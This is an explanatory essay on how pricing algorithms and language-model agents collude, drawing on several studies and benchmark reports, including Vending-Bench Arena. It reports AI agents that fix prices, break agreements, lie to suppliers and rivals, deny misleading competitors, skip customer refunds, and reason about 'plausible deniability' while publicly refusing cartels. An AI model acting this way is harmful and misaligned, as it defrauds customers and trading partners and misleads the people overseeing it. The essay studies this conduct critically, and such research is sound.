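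The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the market with identical goods, a seller who undercuts the cartel price of 6 raises its profit from 8 to almost 16 and then earns nothing, so the threshold is about one half. With four sellers, each earns 4 from the cartel but could still take almost 16 by undercutting, so the threshold rises to about three quarters. In the Stavanger experiment, the threshold was 0.4 and the chance of another round was 0.75, so even students who cared only about their own points could have had reason to cooperate.

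The partner also has to notice when the agreement is broken. If it notices only half the time, the threshold in the running example rises from one third to one half. Punishment stops working if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to keep the agreement in that round, so neither loses anything by breaking it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

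These conditions do not depend on the harm, h. A selfish player who expects enough further rounds will keep the agreement whether each act of keeping it harms the outsider by 3 or by 3,000. To an observer, this player looks just like an insider-only player or a promise-keeper. Keeping an agreement is therefore evidence of a promise-keeping norm only if the observer knows that punishment could not have worked, as in a single round with a stranger.

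### How pricing algorithms learn to charge more

The grim trigger requires no promise, only that each seller reacts to what the other did. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that software can learn to react this way. In the study, simple learning programs set prices in the logit market described earlier. The programs had no knowledge of the market, no means of communicating and no instruction to collude. They still settled on supracompetitive prices, which are higher than competing sellers would reach in a single round. These prices were usually somewhat below the monopoly price.

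The programs used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in, here the two prices from the previous period, and a column for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of what charging that price in that situation is worth, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

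new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the discount factor. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, suppose a cell holds 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best cell in the next row holds 6. The new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The program usually charges the price with the highest value in its row, but sometimes picks one at random to test it. It does this less often over time.

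To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and then both returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness, and think the pattern matters because high prices alone do not prove collusion. In earlier research, output fell even further below the competitive level when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory, which made punishment impossible. Those programs had probably just failed to learn which choices were most profitable.

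Critics have doubted that this would happen in real markets, partly because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing and notes that the outcome depends on details of the algorithm. Slow learning may be the lesser problem, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same market, though only in some runs. There is also some evidence from real prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites a study of German petrol stations. Where two stations were each other's only local rival, their margins rose once both used pricing software, but not if only one did.

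A second dispute is whether the programs really punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched off learning and repeated the test. After a forced price cut, prices fell and then recovered, as before. But in 960 of the pairs, a forced price *rise* also made the rival cut its price. This alone is weak evidence against punishment, because a grim-trigger player might react to any departure from the usual price.

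Their calculation of what a program would earn by breaking the agreement is more damaging. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. But a program that chose the best possible sequence of prices against its partner's fixed strategy would have earned 17.5% more on average. In five pairs trained with a procedure closer to the original, the gain was 10.4%. So the punishment would not deter a selfish player who planned ahead. The programs kept prices high partly because they had stopped experimenting before they found a more profitable strategy.

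What the programs had learned also depended on the partner they trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the average price premium fell by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar fall when they switched the programs' partners, although further learning restored part of the loss. A program that had learned to keep the agreement with anyone who also kept it should have done better with a new partner.

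### High prices without threats

Sellers can also reach high prices when neither uses a strategy designed to punish. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove this for a market in which one seller commits to a learning algorithm and the other then chooses how to price against it.

For example, suppose a buyer will pay up to 10 for something that costs nothing to make, and buys one unit per period from the cheaper seller. The second seller charges 10 in half of the periods and 4 in the rest, at random, whatever the first seller does. The first seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. By charging just under 4, it would always sell and earn almost 4 per period. By charging just under 10, it sells only half the time but earns almost 5 per period on average, so it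 learns to charge just under 10. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it charges 4, and earns an average of 2 per period. The buyer pays about 7 on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero.

The second seller's prices do not depend on what the first one does, so it cannot be threatening anyone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices end up high whenever the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Their numerical evidence suggests prices can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. With a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, there is an equilibrium at such prices, so neither seller could earn more by switching to another algorithm.

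Whether this is free of threats is debatable. The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than the first, but the first would then learn to cut its price too. That prospect discourages undercutting much as a punishment would, even though the first seller's algorithm only tracks what has been profitable. A law against algorithms with explicit threats would still not apply here. However, the result requires two different kinds of seller. If both use common no-regret algorithms in the simple market, the price falls to the competitive level.

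### Language models as sellers

A language model can start with some knowledge of pricing. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the logit market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. Before setting a price, each model received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Neither model was given the demand formula or told that its rival was also a language model, and the two could not exchange messages.

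Fish and colleagues tested two versions of instructions to seek the highest possible long-run profit, with 21 runs of each. One added a reminder not to do anything that undermined profitability. The other invited risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but they were clearly higher with the profitability reminder. With that reminder, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to monopoly profits. The extra information in the other version does not explain the difference, because models given the profitability reminder also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

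The models' notes suggest that they kept prices up partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. It charged 0.039 more on average. Using a sentence about undercutting instead lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers also erased the model's other notes each time, but that cannot explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

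The effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars may be only part of the explanation. They also show only that a model predicts punishment, not that its rival would punish it. Fish and colleagues found that sellers tended to charge less after a rival had charged less, which is consistent with punishment. But a seller maximizing only today's profit also lowers its price when a rival does, because its most profitable price depends on its rival's.

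### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying markets while they were running. They forced a seller in one copy to cut its price for a single period, usually by 10%, and left the other copy alone. Both copies used the same random draws, so any later difference came from the cut, apart from some noise in how the models run. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1, while ignoring the cut counts as 0.

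A seller that only maximises its current profit has a response of about 0.3 to 0.4. Tran and Yu therefore count a rival as *enforcing* high prices only if it responds by more than that and the price cut is unprofitable. They checked the test on programs they had told to punish. They also multiplied all prices by ten. This should not affect a seller that understands the market, but it can expose one that just favours certain numbers.

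The table gives some of their results from the pricing game. On the price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Seller, paired with a copy of itself | Price index | Rival's response to a cut | Does undercutting once pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 0.73 | 1.30 | no |
| Small model trained against its own copies | 0.06 | 0.00 | unclear |
| Small model trained against tit for tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | yes |
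| Small model trained against a cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | no |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 1.86 | 0.09 | yes |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 1.23 | 1.01 | unclear |

The small model is Qwen3-0.6B, which Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for profit. Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its cost, regardless of what its rival did. Against tit for tat, it learned to keep prices high because its rival matched every cut. It did not learn to punish cuts in that setting, since a tit-for-tat rival never cuts first. The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price in about half of all periods unless a costly price war deterred it. Against this rival, the model learned to match each cut, which amounts to playing tit for tat.

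When Tran and Yu paired the model trained against tit for tat with a copy of itself, both sellers charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Two copies of the model trained against the cheater did the same, so an observer who saw only prices and profits could not tell the two pairs apart. In the first pair, each seller behaves as though the other would punish a price cut, but neither would, and a seller that undercut the other would profit. In the second pair, a seller that undercuts by 10% loses money because its rival matches the cut.

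Even the second pair's enforcement is weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. No model learned to wage the price war that would have deterred the cheater, although it would have been profitable. In training, the models tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into the training, the models learned to wage them, but mostly in situations like those they had practised.

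Of nine models prompted without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. (Fish and colleagues report that their own results hold up with GPT-5.2.) GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models also mentioned them, in up to 16% of responses, but did not retaliate, so writing about a price war is poor evidence that a model would start one.

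Tran and Yu's conclusion about Q-learning seems to contradict that of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso because the two studies tested different things. Both found that undercutting for one period is not usually profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also searched for the most profitable long-term plan, and found one that makes undercutting profitable. A test that forces a single price cut can also miss the opposite case, in which a seller tolerates one cut and punishes only persistent cheating.

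The sellers trained against tit for tat learned to keep prices high because cheating that partner was unprofitable. They keep prices high even with a partner that would never punish them, so someone trying to infer their motives could mistake this for loyalty.

### Unlike sellers

In most of these experiments, both sellers ran the same software. Keppo and colleagues varied this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, in the same logit market. They told patient agents to value next period's profit at 95% of this period's, and told short-sighted agents to ignore future profit. Each condition had ten runs.

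| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 by |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

The two short-sighted sellers competed and the two patient ones colluded, as the repeated-game condition predicts. The condition also predicts that collusion will fail between a short-sighted seller and a patient one, yet with that pairing the price stayed 10% above the competitive level. Part of the reason may be that the patient seller kept its own price high. In one typical run it charged about 1.65. The most profitable reply for a seller that ignores the future is then about 1.55, already well above the competitive price of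 1.47. The short-sighted seller charged even more, about 1.60.

Adding sellers eventually weakened collusion. Three patient agents charged 2.00, four charged 1.63, and five never settled on a price. Keppo and colleagues compare these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and so put the four-seller price 11% above the competitive level. But Lee calculates that the competitive price for four sellers is only 1.33, which means the four agents charged about 23% more than the competitive price. Collusion among four sellers was therefore stronger than the 11% figure suggests.

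Lee studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set to a minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. In the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a cartel of all four sellers would earn.

| Sellers | Share of the possible cartel gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 |
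| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers charged an average price of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and lost customers who preferred to buy nothing. Their low profit therefore does not mean that they competed. Measuring collusion by profit alone would have missed that the lost customers were worse off than under a cartel.

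How collusive a market was depended on which models were in it, and mixed markets were not clearly less collusive than uniform ones on average. Gemini always opened at 3.00, above the other models' average, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices. Markets with two GPT sellers rarely settled. With only 20 runs per combination, most of the differences between a mixed market and its uniform counterparts could be due to chance. The best-supported difference is the low profits in the market with one seller of each model.

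Gemini kept prices high, but it earned less on average than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with either. In the market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, a difference large enough to give DeepSeek a much larger share of the profit. After the first 30 periods, Gemini lowered its price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time. It could be mistaken for a loyal partner, or for a selfish one that is bad at punishing undercuts. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also finds that language models try to hold prices up by starting high, and that the resulting prices range from near-monopoly to competitive depending on how firms set up the agents.

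### Sellers that share a model

If two sellers take pricing advice from the same model, they may not need to react to each other. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *LLM Collusion*. In their analysis, the shared model has a tendency to recommend high prices, which changes as its developer retrains it, and its recommendations can follow that tendency more or less closely. Firms often want them to follow it closely because that makes the software more predictable.

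If the model's consistency is below a critical level, prices always end up competitive. Above that level, both competitive and collusive prices are stable, and the model's initial tendency determines which one the sellers reach. This is likely because a consistent model tends to give both sellers the same advice, so a seller told to charge a high price seldom loses its customers to the other. The model still occasionally recommends a low price, which makes the collusion harder to recognise.

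Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, makes a high starting point more likely to last. Small batches vary more by chance, and an unusual one can cause the sellers to start competing again. A developer that retrains rarely to save on computing costs may therefore unintentionally make collusion last longer.

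## What language models do when they can make and break price agreements

In most of the pricing experiments described so far, the sellers could not talk to each other, so they had no agreement to keep or break. When language models can message each other, many propose price floors within a few rounds, and some then undercut the floor they agreed to. Researchers usually tell the models to make as much money as possible, so the results are better evidence of how models pursue profit than of what they would pursue without that instruction.

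### Price floors by the third round

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a Bertrand pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market by coordinating who would cover which niches.

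Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. The test is how far the shared price is above the wholesale price. Matching alone would not prove collusion, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete.

Agents lose nothing by agreeing to a price floor, but keeping to it gets harder as the group grows. With eight sellers of identical goods, the grim trigger deters a selfish seller from undercutting only if the chance of another round is at least seven eighths. The floors are therefore good evidence that the agents saw the advantage of a cartel, though they give little reason to think the agents would have kept to it.

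In another of Anthropic's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to copies of one model acting alike in similar circumstances. Copies could therefore keep an agreement for many rounds without valuing the promise or the partner, and then all abandon it in the same round. If the agents knew when the game would end, reasoning backwards from the last round could also explain the defection. Anthropic expects more varied behavior in real markets, where agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

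### Sellers in an auction

A 2025 experiment, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, put thirteen models from several developers into a simulated auction. Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models, and lasted eight rounds. Buyers submitted sealed bids, sellers submitted sealed asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between their bid and ask. They could also send private messages through a channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp.

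The prompt instructed each model to maximise its cumulative profit and didn't mention coordination. It also described the model as serving "solely as an execution algorithm" while another system handled risk checks. A model could reasonably interpret this to mean that legal concerns were someone else's responsibility.

OpenAI's o3 read the logs afterwards and gave each model an "illegality score" out of 10. The table shows how often the score was 7 or higher.

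| Model | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 47% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 57% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| Grok 4 | 75% |

Some of the messages are clearly attempts to fix prices. In a game where the goods cost 6, Claude Opus 4 suggested that the sellers "hold firm at 70+". GPT-4o arranged to take turns with another seller, one winning this round at 70 and the other winning the next. Claude Sonnet 4 complained that one seller's aggressive pricing was hurting all the others, so at least one seller was not keeping to the price floor the rest wanted.

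The percentages are much less reliable than the messages. The grader, o3, was one of the thirteen models, and its task was to look for evidence of anti-competitive conduct, which may have made it more likely to find some. It graded what the models wrote, which is an imperfect measure of harm to buyers, because a seller who talks about a price floor and then undercuts it harms them less than one who keeps to it. The Claude models and Grok 3 ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the gap between them and the highest-scoring models. A sample graded by competition lawyers would help show how often o3 was right.

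The score also mixes agreements among sellers with agreements between a buyer and a seller. Grok 3 got a 9 partly for telling a buyer, "I'll ask 70, you bid 70." This could be ordinary bargaining, though in a sealed-bid auction it also shuts out their rivals. When the experimenters stopped sellers from messaging each other, some models made more of these buyer-seller deals. DeepSeek R1 proposed that a buyer bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut everyone else. That deal hurts the other traders, whereas a price floor hurts the buyers. None of them is strictly an outsider, since they could bid, ask and send messages too.

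### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has studied price agreements over much longer games. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete at one location and can email, trade with and pay each other, according to TechFeed. The simulated customers are the outsiders in this game.

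In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World's summary. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes its reaction: "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it, so it was hardly acting in the cartel's joint interest.

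Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models did. In June the company ran five Arena games with Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a new Claude model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did.

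In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even allowing for that, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

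Fable 5's written reasoning was a poor predictor of its later behavior. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Customers could then pay cartel prices even without an agreement between the sellers.

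Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour rather than how much harm it does. Alternatively, Fable 5's training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

A harder problem is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If no real customer loses anything, the harm, h, is zero, and even an all-party player has no reason to break the agreement. A model that fixes prices in Vending-Bench might therefore still care about real customers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not think this is a reason to dismiss the results. According to Inc. Russia, he believes that people usually know the difference between a game and real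 life, but that nobody has established that current models do.

### A floor of $2.15 and a price of $2.14

The three competitors in the July 2026 Arena games were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each had information that the others were AI systems, but they appeared only under human pseudonyms.

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one agreement. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. It promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

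A rough calculation shows why this was attractive. Suppose 300 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and the three sellers share them equally when their prices match.

| | Sol's profit | Each rival's profit | Customers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 | $645 |
| Sol charges $2.14 for a day | $192 | $0 | $642 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $64 | $64 | $642 |

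Sol gains $127 on the first day, its rivals lose a total of $130, and the customers save $3. As in the earlier cartel example, a price cut this small fits self-interest, not concern for customers.

The customers in the simulation seem to have behaved roughly like this. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus 5 lowered its price to $2.14 the next day. In the example, if the rival only matches the cut, Sol loses just $1 a day from then on, so it would take 127 days to cancel the first day's gain. To deter such a cut, a rival would have to start a price war rather than just match the new price.

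Sol then complained to the simulated management about Opus 5 and asked for a fine or a disqualification, although Sol had broken the same agreement first. A player that believed in keeping promises might well report a broken one, but it would not have broken its own first. The complaint makes more sense as an attempt to get management to punish a competitor. Management never acted on any complaint. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every email to management got the same automatic reply, which said that the report might or might not lead to action.

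### Broken truces and unpaid refunds

Andon Labs later confirmed in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. These are totals, and a model that makes more truces has more to break, so Opus 5 did not necessarily break the largest share of its truces.

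Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 negotiated price floors while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. The model also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. In the pricing experiments without communication, few models punished a rival's price cut. Opus 5 at least threatened to punish rivals, though emailing a threat didn't require it to give up any profit.

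At one point, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. According to TechRepublic, it later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, including proposals to set price floors or divide up the products.

The models' instructions may explain much of the cheating. TechRepublic describes their mission as making more money than the other models, which makes a rival's gain a loss. In the running example, two insiders who both keep the agreement earn 4 each, so neither is ahead. If only one breaks it, that player earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both break it, they are level again. A player whose goal is to finish ahead therefore gains nothing from a cartel that everyone keeps, but has a good reason to propose one that it intends to break.

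Refunds are better evidence of concern for customers than broken price agreements, because refunds cost the seller money. TechRepublic reports that across the six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A selfish seller would reason the same way, so Opus 5 probably didn't break its price agreements out of concern for customers.

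Sol's refunds are harder to interpret. They come to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of the roughly $7,400 final balance TechFeed reports for Sol. Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Sol may have given some weight to customers' interests, followed customer service conventions or expected refunds to be good for business. The one-cent price cut counts against the first explanation. Comparing the share of valid complaints that Sol and Opus 5 each refunded would also be fairer, since they may have received different numbers of them.

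### Newer models that turned cartels down

In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games with three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. None of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Opus 5.5 did not become honest or generous in other ways. It still refused customers refunds, and in a solo game it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. (Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.) A model that turned down cartels for the customers' sake would probably have paid more refunds. Opus 5.5's behaviour fits better with a rule against price-fixing, similar to the "obey the law" rule described earlier but limited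 to one offence.

The other two models also misbehaved. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Withdrawing the stock would have cost it money, so that promise is a better test of a promise-keeping norm than a promise to collude with rivals. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds and wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments.

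Four games with one set of competitors cannot show how these models would respond to a persistent recruiter. In the June games, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations but never made one, so it would have appeared innocent in a game without Fable 5. Opus 5.5's thirty rejections are better evidence that it would refuse a recruiter than the absence of cartels is for the other two models. But Opus 5.5 could still have quietly matched its rivals' prices without an agreement, as Fable 5 had planned to do, and only the prices would show whether it did.

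The three sellers in September, who had no cartel, made more money than the sellers in July. They finished with $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 on average, or about $26,600 together, compared with about $17,600 in July. But GPT-6 Sol also made one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran a machine on its own, so better purchasing or stocking could hide whatever the sellers gave up by not colluding.

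### Joining one player against the others

In a price agreement, a selfish player wants to join and then cheat. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studies the earlier decision of whether to join a secret alliance at all. It uses two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and make claims about them, and the next player can challenge a claim. In Cleanup, players gather apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and they can freeze each other for five turns.

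Before or during play, one model was offered a tool, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. If the model accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. Neither faced a penalty for refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. Fewer pairs formed than these rates suggest, because some models chose partners that refused. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 97% of the time, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers of hints and 30% of its offers of the message channel led to an alliance. For most of the other models that accepted the tools, nearly every offer led to an alliance.

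The tools hurt the excluded players. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this with four smaller models, using an equality score that is 1 when all players earn the same. In Cleanup, equality was 0.94 without a tool, 0.79 with the hints and 0.67 with the message channel. The excluded players almost stopped cleaning the river or freezing others, and their own scores barely rose after that.

In Liar's Bar, 74% of the private messages contained a pact not to challenge the partner. Allied players went from challenging a claim at 98% of opportunities to 31%, and their scores rose from about 10 points a game to about 32. They seem to have largely kept their pacts, but doing so was also to their advantage, so the result is not evidence that they valued the promise.

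Refusing an alliance should be better evidence that a model cares about the excluded players or about fairness than undercutting a cartel is, because refusing means giving up an advantage, while undercutting usually makes money. But whether models refused depended heavily on how Zeng and Rudzicz worded the offer. Each cell below gives the percentage of offers a model accepted, first for the message channel and then for the hints.

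| Model | Offer says the tool is unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 3, 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100, 98 | 100, 100 | 0, 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0, 0 | 58, 90 | 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | 100, 49 | 0, 0 |

The neutral offer still said that the tool was private and exclusive, so the tool would harm the other players just as much. If Qwen and Claude had refused because of that harm, they should have refused again, unless they failed to work out the harm for themselves. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording.

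Claude's first set of refusals is weak evidence of fairness for another reason. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered tools that were openly available to every player on equal terms, Qwen accepted them all and Claude refused them all. Claude may simply have been suspicious of tools offered in the middle of a game. Under neutral wording, however, both models accepted the secret tools more often than harmless ones, so they were not just accepting every offer.

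Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout, which is open to dispute. The original offer presented the tool as coming from the game's designer, and players may reasonably assume that the designer's offers are within the rules. When the researchers left out any mention of the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the message channel fell from 100% to 52%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100% to zero. Neither model accepted the hints less often. The designer's apparent permission seems to have led some models to accept the message channel, but it can't explain most of the acceptances.

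In samples of 40 explanations from each model, GPT-4.1 and Claude both often acknowledged that the tool was unfair. GPT-4.1 accepted it anyway, citing the strategic benefit, while Claude refused on grounds of fairness. Like Fable 5's remarks about price-fixing, GPT-4.1's explanations show that a model can call an act unfair without giving the unfairness much weight in its decision.

### Removing the instruction to win

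In one version of the experiment, Zeng and Rudzicz deleted the instruction to maximise survival and points, but kept the rules, the scoring and the offer that described the tool as unfair.

| Model | Channel, with instruction | Channel, without | Hints, with instruction | Hints, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
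| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the instruction to win, the eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not change their answers at all. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the instruction had caused most of the acceptances of hints. In a separate set of 20 offers without it, GPT-4.1 refused 18 times and mentioned fairness every time. Many of its earlier explanations had also mentioned fairness, but the instruction to win had outweighed it.

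This makes it risky to infer a selfish objective from the price agreements. In Anthropic's game, the auction and Vending-Bench, the models had been told to pursue profit, and some might have treated customers quite differently without that instruction. Other models might have colluded anyway, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did here. Even this version does not show what goal a model pursues when nobody has set it one, because the scoring system still made clear what counted as winning.

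*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* proposes the opposite test, which is to forbid coordinating prices and see whether the models obey. Many probably would, since all the larger models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested mostly refused when the offer raised ethical concerns. But a model that stopped colluding because of the new rule would also be following an instruction, so its obedience would be no better evidence of whether it cares about customers than its pursuit of profit was.

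## What models trained on a stated moral objective do

Two groups have trained models on written moral objectives using the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers don't have to infer those objectives from the models' behaviour. The models mostly learned to cooperate, but neither group's training included a third party, so it could not teach them whether to protect one. When one group's models later set prices, they charged less than their moral formula predicts.

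### A Kantian formula for two players

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The selfish version was meant to maximise its own payoff. The other was meant to add a moral concern based on Kant's idea that people should follow only rules they could want everyone to follow. It scores each strategy like this:

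score = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the partner it expects + κ × own payoff if the partner used the same strategy.

A player with κ (kappa) at 0 is selfish, and moral concern grows as κ approaches 1. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5.

Each version learned from 400 worked examples of a dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. Every example had different payoffs and ended with a step-by-step calculation of the best strategy. The examples assumed that the partner had a 33% chance of cooperating when moving first and a 28% chance of returning cooperation, which were the average guesses people in an earlier experiment had made about one another.

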